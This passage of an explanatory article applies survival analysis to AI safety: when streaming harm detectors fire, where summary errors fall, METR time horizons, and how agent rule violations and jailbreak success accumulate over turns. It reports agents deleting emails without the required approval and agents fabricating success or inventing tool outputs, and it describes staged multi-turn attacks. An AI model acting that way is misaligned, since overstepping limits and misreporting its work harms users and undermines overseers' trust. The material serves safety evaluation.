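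Fang and colleagues attribute the early reactions to detectors overfitting to isolated keywords. But the training targets may explain some of the gap. Qwen3Guard-Stream learned to react where most continuations become unsafe, which may be before the first harmful word. Li, Sheng and colleagues likewise trained their detector to anticipate harm, and it reached its verdicts after 18% of the tokens on average. Correct anticipation is an error if the goal is to date the first visible violation, but it is what an operator wants. The drawback, according to *FreoStream* (2026), is that streaming detectors often block sensitive but harmless text because they lack the tokens still to come.

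Testing whether a detector anticipates harm or relies on a crude shortcut requires similar responses that stay safe. Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt, a response that turns harmful partway through and a response that never does. They tested a detector trained only on their first corpus, where nearly all harm starts at the first token. It flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and only the safe response in none. A detector that used the response text would sometimes flag only the safe response, so the researchers concluded that this one relied on the prompt. On the harmful responses, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset.

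Training on matched pairs reduced the problem but had a drawback. In an earlier round of the project, a detector trained further on such pairs caught 72.6% of onsets, while a version averaged with the original detector caught 47.6%. But the averaged version had a better F1 score (81.0 against 76.3), which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms.

Ant Group's tests also show that a detector can be the best at recognizing harmful responses but worse than others at locating the harm within them. The tests measured how likely a detector was to score a randomly chosen unsafe item higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Ant Group's reimplementation of Kelp had the best average for whole responses, 0.991. For individual tokens it scored 0.919, the lowest of the five detectors that read the model's internal states, while the best SingProbe version scored 0.948.

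### A hazard for every token

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a detector that uses the survival formulas directly. It works in four steps:

1. At each token, the detector reads the language model's internal activations and matches them to one of 800 recurring patterns.
2. A small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, turns this input into a hazard q(t) between 0 and 1.
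3. The detector combines the hazards into a cumulative risk, R(t) = 1 − (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(t)). This is one minus the survival function, so it can never fall as the response grows.
4. If R(t) crosses a threshold, which was 0.5 in the main tests, the operator can stop the response.

The difficulty is that the researchers had no token-level onset labels, so they trained the hazards on whole-response labels, using only the cumulative risk at the last token, R(T). Apart from weights that balance the two classes, the training loss is −ln R(T) for a harmful response and −ln(1 − R(T)) for a safe one. Neither expression depends on how the risk is distributed over the tokens.

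A harmful response of three tokens is enough to show the problem. These three hazard sequences place the danger at the start, throughout and at the end:

| Hazards at tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Cumulative risk after each token | First token with risk above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.784, 0, 0 | 0.784, 0.784, 0.784 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.64, 0.784 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0.784 | 0, 0, 0.784 | 3 |

The final risk is 0.784 each time, so the loss is always 0.243. The label therefore provides no basis for preferring one sequence over another, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would trigger at three different tokens. In the terms of the previous section, a whole-response label is an onset interval that runs from the first token to the last.

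A token-level label would distinguish the three sequences. If an annotator placed the onset at token 3, the likelihood would be (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × q(3), which is 0 for the first, 0.144 for the second and 0.784 for the third.

In practice, training on many responses limits where the network can place the hazard, because the same network has to fit all of them. Suppose a disclaimer opens both safe and harmful responses. Any hazard on the disclaimer raises the loss on the safe ones, so training pushes the hazard toward text that appears mainly in harmful responses. But that text shows where harmful and safe responses begin to differ, which may not be where the harm begins. If harmful prompts mostly receive harmful responses in the training data, the activations at the first token already help predict the label, because they reflect the prompt. The network could then put most of the hazard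 on the first token and still fit the labels well.

Garg and colleagues caution that a threshold crossing does not establish the exact token where harm begins. Small hazards can also accumulate until the cumulative risk crosses the threshold at a point where nothing notable happens. If every token had a hazard of 0.1%, the cumulative risk would pass 0.5 at token 693, regardless of the text.

The comparison between TRACE and Kelp shows how much the timing depends on the detector. On InternLM3-8B's responses to one set of prompts, the median first detection was 10.8% of the way through the response for Kelp and 17.0% for TRACE. Both detectors ran on the same corpus, though they caught somewhat different sets of harmful responses (82.4% of them for Kelp and 87.0% for TRACE). Neither median can be taken as the typical onset without checking it against labeled positions.

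### Where factual errors fall in long answers

For factual errors, researchers can check each statement against a source document, so they don't need a detector to estimate where the errors are. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had language models summarize long documents. They broke each summary into small factual claims and used a separate model to score how well the document supported each claim. They then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part.

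| Model and document length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 7,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Llama's summaries became less faithful toward the end in almost every setting. Mistral's often showed no decline or were least faithful at the beginning. With documents of 8,000 tokens, however, the last fifth of its summaries was the least faithful. Human-written summaries of news articles became less faithful in the middle and recovered at the end, which suggests the decline toward the end isn't simply a feature of summaries.

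Yang and colleagues found a possible cause in the models' attention, the mechanism that weights earlier text when a model generates the next token. Llama's attention to the last sentence of its own summary was nearly four times its attention to the first or middle sentence, whereas Mistral's was spread about evenly across the three. This is a correlation in two models. Summarizing the document in chunks and merging the results nearly removed Llama's decline, reducing the gap between the last fifth and the average of the others from 10.3 points to 2.0. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

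*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three models that describe images. The models mentioned objects that weren't in the image more often later in their descriptions. Experiments that altered the image or the text context suggested that context, not just length, was an underlying cause.

Length can also distort these comparisons. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones. Only long answers reach word 500, so an error rate measured there comes from a more error-prone group. The rate could rise with word position even if no answer got worse as it went on. Dividing each answer into fifths, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this problem because every answer contributes to every part.

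The first error can come early even when the error rate rises through a response. Suppose each fifth of a summary contains ten claims, and the chance that a claim is wrong rises from 24% in the first fifth to 39% in the last. (These figures roughly treat one minus Llama's support score as an error rate.) If errors were independent, the chance of getting through the first ten claims without one would be 0.76 to the tenth power, or about 6%, so the first error would fall in the first fifth of about 94% of summaries.

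## What to measure time in: tokens, steps, task length or chances to misbehave

Harm in a single response can seem to begin early or late depending on whether we measure its position in words or as a percentage of the response's length. Agent runs can be measured in even more units, and the choice affects whether the hazard seems to rise, fall or stay level.

Suppose an agent has a hazard of 2% at every step. It writes 100 tokens per step for the first ten steps and 400 per step after that, because it has more results to discuss. If every token within a step carries the same risk, the hazard per token is about 2%/100, or 0.02%, during the first ten steps and 2%/400, or 0.005%, afterwards. The hazard per token therefore falls by three quarters after the tenth step, even though the hazard per step is constant. Both descriptions are correct and give the same result, that 67% of runs have not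 yet misbehaved after 20 steps, or 5,000 tokens.

Output per step does vary in practice. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) had Qwen3-8B work through chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. When the chain doubled from 24 to 48 steps, output rose from 144 to 195 tokens per step. If the hazard per step were the same in both chains, the hazard per token would be 26% lower in the longer one. When the calculations didn't depend on each other, output fell from 54 to 48 tokens per step, so under the same assumption the hazard per token would be about an eighth higher in the longer task.

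If some runs use more tokens per step than others, changing the unit can change the order of the failures. A run that fails at step 3 after 5,000 tokens comes before one that fails at step 10 after 1,000 tokens when time is measured in steps, but after it when time is measured in tokens. Comparisons between models can also change. Suppose models C and D both have a hazard of 1% per step, but C writes 100 tokens per step and D writes 500. On a 30-step task, each fails 26% of the time. If the tester instead gives each model 10,000 tokens, C fails 63% of the time and D fails 18% of the time, because C takes 100 steps and D takes only 20.

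The right unit therefore depends on the question:

| Unit | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token | How much text does the model write before harm appears? | Wordy models look safer |
| Turn | How many messages can a user send before the model gives way? | One turn can contain a single action or dozens |
| Step | How many actions does the agent take before it first misbehaves? | Listing files and deleting them both count as one step |
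| Human task time | How long a task, by human standards, can the agent complete? | It measures the task's difficulty, not the agent's progress through it |
| Safety-critical opportunity | How often does the agent break a rule when it has the chance? | Someone has to decide what counts as a chance |

Sometimes each step is also one opportunity, as in the marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, where the agent could take the small reward at every step. In most agent runs, though, many steps offer no chance to do anything harmful. A tester who records the token, turn and step number of every action can choose among these units later.

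### Success by length of task

The best-known survival analysis of AI agents uses human task time. METR maintains a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person, from one second to more than 20 hours (METR, 2026). Each model attempts each task several times. METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, then fits a curve of success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

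Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose a task consists of many small subtasks, the agent must get all of them right, and the chance of failure is the same for every minute that a person would need. Success then declines exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. If H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

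S(t) = (1/2)^(t/H)

With a half-life of one hour, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Each doubling of the length squares the chance of success. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

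Human success didn't fit as well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different abilities.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with task length:

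S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

In a Weibull curve, λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with task length if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted this result and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as a constant hazard, which is a special case of it, but k was significantly below 1 for every model, and this persuaded Ord.

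Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, in which a long task is harder mainly because its hardest part is likely to be harder. Suppose each task draws a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length, and each model draws a number of random scores in proportion to its ability. The model succeeds if its best score beats the task's worst difficulty. With n(M) draws for the model and n(T) for the task, the highest of all the draws is equally likely to be any one of them, so

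Probability of success = n(M) / (n(M) + n(T))

If the two numbers are equal for a one-hour task, the model completes 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, of two-hour tasks and 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of four-hour tasks. These rates follow the log-logistic curve that METR fits, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), when the slope β is 1. Hilton checked the predicted slope of 1 against METR's fits for 14 models and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13. Most were slightly below 1, which Hilton attributes to noise in the human task times.

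All of these curves can describe an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, but they give different answers elsewhere:

| Curve | Success at 15 minutes | At 2 hours | At 4 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 25% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 66% | 41% | 31% | 0.04 seconds |
| Hilton's model | 80% | 33% | 20% | 36 seconds |

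The second and fourth curves nearly coincide at two and four hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. The gap is larger on METR's actual data. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. The 0.04 seconds in the table, which uses the human value of k, is far below the length of the shortest task in the suite, and such extrapolations mean little.

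More data of the same kind would help only in very large amounts. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of them mislabeled. In a later comparison, METR found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then be steeper.

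Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed any smooth relationship between the two in data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except that it barely changed among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Success hardly falls as tasks get longer within that range, so a survival curve would show a hazard near zero there. That would not mean that agents stop making mistakes two minutes into their work.

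The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fell within about a factor of three of its best estimate for the task. It also leaves out people who failed, although someone who gives up after five hours provides evidence that the task takes longer than that. This is the censoring problem that the Kaplan–Meier estimator handles. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

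### Why these curves don't date failures within a run

METR records whether an attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. Each point on the curve comes from a different set of tasks, so a hazard that falls with task length need not fall during any single run. Hilton's model, for example, makes a single comparison between the AI's best score and the task's worst difficulty, with no sequence of steps and no moment of failure. Yet treating its curve as a survival curve gives a hazard of 1/(H + t), which falls as t grows. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can also make the hazard appear to fall.

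Treating task length as time within a run means assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with the chained calculations and found that it did not hold. The first 24 steps of each 48-step chain were identical to a 24-step chain, and the model attempted 100 such pairs eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued. The difference was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, at 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps of 48-step and 96-step chains. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

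These results come from small open models doing arithmetic, and may differ for agent tasks. But Zhao also proved that data on final outcomes generally aren't enough to detect whether longer tasks make their own early steps harder. Detecting this requires a record of whether each run is still correct at some fixed point along the way.

Human task time also doesn't give the length of the agent's run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person two hours might take an agent 20 steps or 200.

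Finally, the event in these data is failing the task, which is different from misbehaving. An agent that deletes a user's photos to make room and then completes its eight-hour assignment may count as a success, while one that stops and reports that it is stuck counts as a failure. A long time horizon therefore doesn't imply a low hazard of misbehavior. An agent with a long horizon may even be given work with more chances to do harm.

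### Counting the chances to misbehave

A safety-critical opportunity is a moment when a violation is possible, such as when an agent is about to delete a file, send a payment or run a script. Suppose an agent breaks the rules at 5% of its opportunities. A 30-step research task with three opportunities has a 14% chance of at least one violation, and a 30-step cleanup task with 20 opportunities has a 64% chance. The two tasks have the same hazard per opportunity but very different hazards per step. A tester who knows the hazard per opportunity can estimate the risk of a new task by counting its opportunities.

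The number of opportunities to misbehave depends partly on the agent's own behavior. A cautious agent may move files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them and so never face the dangerous choice, while a reckless one may go looking for files to delete. The two may look equally safe if a tester reports only the share of opportunities that ended in a violation, so the report should also give the number of opportunities per run.

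Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied one kind of violation at such moments. A user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent does so. After a long conversation about other things, the user asks it to resume the cleanup but doesn't repeat the rule. The agent starts deleting emails without asking, even though nobody has attacked it or withdrawn the rule. The researchers call this failure GHOST, short for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns".

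Their benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. In one of them, the user tells the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. The conversation then moves on to the literature of Kyoto, Japanese writing and Bauhaus architecture before the user returns to the file. Each scenario comes in four versions, for 412 instances in total. The history between the first request and its resumption is either short or long, and the user either restates the rule on returning or leaves it in the earlier messages. The long histories contain about 6,000 tokens and between 56 and 160 messages. (Shen and colleagues count each message as a turn, so their "84 turns" are 42 turns in the sense used here.)

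They ran every version five times per model. An unsafe completion is a run in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule. GPT-5.5 had the following rates:

| History | Rule restated | Rule only in earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The combination of a long history and an unrepeated rule raised the rate twelvefold, though neither raised it by itself. In 11.5% of matched pairs (95% interval 6.4% to 17.1%), GPT-5.5 completed the task safely with the rule restated and unsafely without it. For the other six models, the figure ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

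Such figures can understate the risk from an agent that often fails to finish tasks. With a long history and no reminder, Llama-3.1-8B completed the task unsafely in 25.0% of runs and safely in 3.5%, and made no meaningful progress in half of them. Of the tasks it completed, 88% were unsafe, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5. Shen and colleagues don't use this share as a main measure, because an agent's inability to finish tasks, or its readiness to block them, can distort it. But it gives a better idea of what might happen if Llama became more capable without becoming safer.

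Each SCARBench scenario has only one sensitive action, so the benchmark measures the hazard at a single opportunity under four conditions, not how the hazard changes over a series of opportunities. A long history raises the hazard at an opportunity without adding opportunities. In the regression described earlier, the length of the history would therefore be a characteristic x, and the opportunity's position in the series would be the time t.

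### When a violation is certain to happen eventually

Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that keep meeting such opportunities. Suppose that at opportunity k, whatever has happened so far, an agent that is still safe has a hazard of at least ε(k). If the sum ε(1) + ε(2) + ε(3) + … is infinite and the opportunities never stop, the agent will eventually commit a violation with probability 1. The proof has three steps:

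1. Let P(n) be the probability of being safe through opportunity n. Like any survival function, it is the product of the chances of getting past each opportunity. Each of these is at most 1 − ε(k), so P(n) ≤ (1 − ε(1)) × (1 − ε(2)) × … × (1 − ε(n)).
2. For any number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). Replacing each factor in this way gives P(n) ≤ e^(−(ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(n))).
3. As n grows, the sum in the exponent goes to infinity and the right-hand side goes to zero. An agent that stays safe forever is safe through every n, so the probability of staying safe forever is at most P(n) for every n. It must therefore be zero.

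The opportunities don't have to be independent, because the bound ε(k) holds after any safe history.

No real agent runs forever, so it is more useful to calculate the chance of a violation over a finite number of opportunities. With a hazard of 1% at every opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in 200 opportunities is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Even very good test results may not rule out such a risk. Shen and colleagues built a safeguard that restates old rules when they become relevant and checks each action before it takes effect. With it, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs with a long history and no reminder. But if the true hazard were 0.5% and the runs were independent, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no failures in 515 runs. At that hazard, the chance of at least one violation in 200 opportunities would be 63%.

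A hazard that is always above zero doesn't guarantee a violation, because it may shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite. Suppose the hazard at opportunity k is 1/(k + 1)², which gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of getting past opportunity k is then

1 − 1/(k + 1)² = k(k + 2)/(k + 1)²

When one multiplies these fractions together, most of the factors cancel:

P(n) = (1/2) × (n + 2)/(n + 1)

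The probability that a run is still safe is 3/4 after one opportunity, 2/3 after two and 0.5025 after 200. It approaches one half, so half of all runs never misbehave, even though the hazard never reaches zero.

A short test of these two agents would favor the one that is worse for long-term use. After two opportunities, a third of the runs with the shrinking hazard have failed, compared with 2% of those with the constant hazard. The agent with the constant hazard has the smaller share of failed runs through opportunity 67 and the larger share from opportunity 68 on.

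What happens between opportunities determines which case is closer to a real agent's behavior. If an agent asks for approval before its first deletion, the request puts the rule back into recent messages, which may lower the hazard at the next deletion. If 6,000 tokens of other conversation separate each deletion from the last mention of the rule, the hazard may stay near the 12.4% that GPT-5.5 showed. At that rate, 73% of runs would contain a violation within ten opportunities. Testing this would require scenarios with many sensitive actions in a row, which SCARBench doesn't have.

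## Whether risk rises or falls as a run goes on

The hazard rises over a run if an agent's mistakes accumulate and make later misbehavior more likely. It stays constant if every step carries the same independent chance of failure. It can fall because agents settle into safe behavior, but also because some runs are much riskier than others. Risky runs tend to fail early and leave the risk set, so the average hazard of the remaining runs drops even if no run has become safer.

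The reason average risk falls matters to an operator who wants to relax supervision after a run begins without misbehavior. Relaxing it is reasonable if agents become less likely to misbehave as their runs go on. But if the average fell only because most of the risky runs have already failed, a risky run that hasn't failed yet is still as dangerous as it was at the start.

Even a small constant hazard makes long runs likely to fail. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports that agents' success on multi-step workflows follows a geometric law with the same reliability at every step, which means the hazard is constant. The projected success rate for a hundred-step task is 24%, which implies a hazard of about 1.4% per step.

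*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to manipulation, a simulation of a simplified New York City in which 150 agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to talk them into passing billboards. The travelers rejected more than 90% of individual suggestions to visit a billboard, but in every version of the simulation at least 70.7% of them visited one. If a traveler has an independent 10% chance of accepting each suggestion, the chance of accepting at least one of twelve is 72%. But the researchers attribute most of the remaining failures to delayed or indirect influence, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

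### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest evidence of a rising hazard comes from a simple arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the hazard had stayed at 1% per turn, 86% of runs would still have been free of mistakes by then. The hazard must have averaged at least 4.5% per turn, so it rose from its low starting level.

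The researchers tested whether accuracy fell because the conversation was getting longer or because the model was influenced by its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even when all the past answers were correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

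Self-conditioning can't explain a rising hazard for the *first* mistake, because a run leaves the risk set as soon as it makes one, so every run still at risk has an error-free history. The test with correct past answers reproduces this condition, and in that test the very large models barely deteriorated over 100 turns.

Earlier errors can still raise the hazard of misbehavior if they are a different kind of event. Suppose an agent has failed five times to fix a bug but has reported each failure honestly. It is still at risk of its first lie, and the failed attempts may make a lie more likely. In the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues labeled, the agent usually began fabricating success at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable, which fits this pattern.

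*Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes another late change, which it calls a meltdown. An agent that was wrong but coherent begins to repeat itself, contradict itself and invent tool outputs. The paper detects the onset from the entropy of recent tool calls, a measure of how varied they are. If an agent keeps making the same call, the entropy is zero. Because the measure needs a window of several calls, it can't date the onset to an exact step.

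Reasoning before each answer may remove much of the self-conditioning effect. Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their past answers were right or wrong, even when all of them were wrong. For models without a thinking mode, removing the earlier history helped, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. The researchers also report self-conditioning outside arithmetic, in agent benchmarks such as ALFWorld and WebShop. The size of the effect in current reasoning agents is uncertain because the thinking-mode result comes from one family of models on one simple task.

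### Attackers who build up pressure

In safety tests, the hazard also depends on when the tester applies pressure. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces. A second model played the user and adapted its requests to the agent's replies. The benchmark has 35 scenarios and 22 kinds of attack, and its runs average 14.7 turns.

The paper plots when 16 unsafe runs failed. None failed in the first four turns, three had failed by turn 5, eight by turn 11, thirteen by turn 13 and all by turn 19. The hazard appears to rise strongly in these runs, but they aren't typical of the more than 500 unsafe runs in the benchmark. Mistral Large 3, the weakest model, was unsafe in 58% of full-length runs and in 18% of runs even when the test allowed only one turn.

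The paper's results for different turn limits suggest a falling hazard for several models. The last three columns below are calculated from the unsafe rates, as if every run had continued until it failed or reached the limit:

| Model | Unsafe with 1, 4 and 8 turns | Hazard at turn 1 | Average hazard, turns 2–4 | Average hazard, turns 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 18%, 35%, 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
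| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12%, 24%, 33% | 12% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5%, 11%, 17% | 5% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1%, 3%, 5% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The decline for GPT-5.6 Terra is too small to rely on, because the paper rounds its rates to whole percentages. If some runs ended safely before the limit, the calculation also exaggerates the decline for every model, because it still counts those runs as at risk after they ended.

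Late failures in BLINDSPOT may be due to the design of the attacks. Fourteen of the 22 kinds of attack unfold in stages, and only three consist of a single attempt. In one example, the user first asks for a harmless summary of a sales report, then asks for individual customers' records, claims that a manager has approved the request, and wants the data sent outside the company. The agent can't comply with the request for records before it is made, so its hazard per turn may rise even if its hazard per opportunity is constant.

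The attacker also learns during the run. Asif and colleagues compared their adaptive user with one that could not see the agent's previous reply. Adaptation raised the unsafe rate from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The hazard in such a test could therefore rise because the attacker is improving, even if the agent is not getting worse.

Failures came earlier in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, where the simulated user applies pressure from the first message. In one scenario, the user begins by mentioning an urgent occupancy deadline and by the third message is asking the agent to close a building permit although the fire inspection is still pending. The main tests allowed four turns. When the researchers repeated 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns, the share of unsafe episodes rose only from 43.3% to 49.4%.

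If every safe episode had continued to the limit, these rates would imply an average hazard of 13% per turn over the first four turns and 1.9% over the next six. However, an episode ends when the agent gives its final answer, so many agents probably weren't at risk in the later turns. The hazard among those still working must have been higher than 1.9%, but calculating it requires knowing how many there were.

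The timing also differed considerably between models. Among the unsafe episodes the researchers analyzed in detail, GPT-4o-mini first acted unsafely within the first two turns in nine of ten episodes, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so in none of ten. A single curve for all twelve models would describe neither of these two well.

### What the marshmallow experiment measures

In the marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, the hazard was highest at the first step. An attacker's timing can't explain this, because the agents faced the same choice at every step. (The reported share of runs that took the early reward, 17.6%, seems to be an average over experimental conditions. The raw count of 14,025 runs is 16.6% of the 84,540.)

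The rules allowed agents to take the reward "at any time", so the experiment doesn't measure safety. An agent that took it after saying it would wait was at most inconsistent. The eight models, which include Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind current ones.

The overall curve also combines models with different patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. The hazard for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite spiked in the first two or three steps. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it spiked early and rose again over the last six steps.

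The agents' stated reasons also changed over time. In the first six steps, 43% of the agents that took the reward cited impulse or craving. In the last six, 16% did, while 42% weighed costs and benefits and 20% mentioned fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models were reproducing how people write about self-control, or that the growing wait made fatigue a natural thing to mention, and they don't conclude that the models became tired.

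The change may also come from which agents were left. The researchers had told some agents to play a child and others a senior. Among those that took the reward, 54% of the "children" gave impulse as the reason, while 64% of the "seniors" weighed costs and benefits. If the "children" mostly failed early, later explanations would come from a different group, so the reasons would shift even if no agent's reasoning changed. When the researchers removed the assigned roles, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter, which is consistent with the spike coming mainly from a few risky roles.

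This kind of selection was directly visible in the experiment, where some agents could see whether their peers had taken the reward. For any one agent, the share of peers that had taken it could only grow. But the average share seen by agents that had not yet taken it sometimes fell, because agents that had seen many peers take the reward were more likely to take it themselves and drop out of the average.

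### How a mixture of cases makes the hazard fall

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases once each. Half are risky, with a constant hazard of 20% per step, and half are fairly safe, with a constant hazard of 1%. The tester can't tell which are which and calculates one hazard for all of them.

| Step | Risky runs still at risk | Safer runs still at risk | Share that are risky | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
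| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 205 | 480 | 30% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 67 | 457 | 13% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 7 | 413 | 2% | 1.3% |

The pooled hazard falls by two thirds between steps 1 and 10, but no individual run becomes safer. Each of the 67 risky runs that reach step 10 still has a 20% chance of failing at that step.

A short formula gives the size of the fall. Let q be a run's own constant hazard, let h(t) be the average of q among the runs at risk at step t, and let V(t) be its variance. A run gets through the step with probability 1 − q, so the average hazard at the next step is the mean of q(1 − q) divided by the mean of 1 − q. The mean of q² equals V(t) + h(t)², which gives

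h(t + 1) = h(t) − V(t) / (1 − h(t))

At step 1, the hazard averages 0.105 across cases, with a variance of 0.095², or about 0.009. The pooled hazard therefore falls by 0.009/0.895, or about 0.01, to 9.5% at step 2. It falls faster when the cases differ more.

Since a variance is never negative, a mixture of constant hazards can't produce a rising pooled hazard. A rise that is too large to be noise, such as the one in the running-total experiment, is therefore evidence that the risk increases in at least some runs. A fall is ambiguous, and can occur even when the risk increases in every run. Suppose every hazard in the example grew by 5% of its value at each step, so that by step 10 each was 55% higher than at the start. The pooled hazard would still fall from 10.5% to 3.9%.

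*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this effect in repeated attempts by language models. For a single problem with a chance p of success on each attempt, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over many problems, this probability shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of k, because a few problems with extremely low chances of success come to dominate the average. Earlier work had found the same power law when attackers repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests. If the share of requests the model still has not answered after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b), the pooled hazard is roughly b/k. This hazard halves each time the number of attempts doubles, even if the model's chance of answering any particular request on each attempt never changes.

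### Repeating a harmful prompt

The same ambiguity affects a survival analysis of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) tested three small models (Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B) on 60 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Each prompt was sent up to ten times with the same wording. A larger model judged the replies, and the attempts stopped at the first harmful one. Time is measured in attempts.

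| Model | Prompts still resisted after 5 attempts | After 10 attempts | Average hazard, attempts 1–5 | Average hazard, attempts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 93% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

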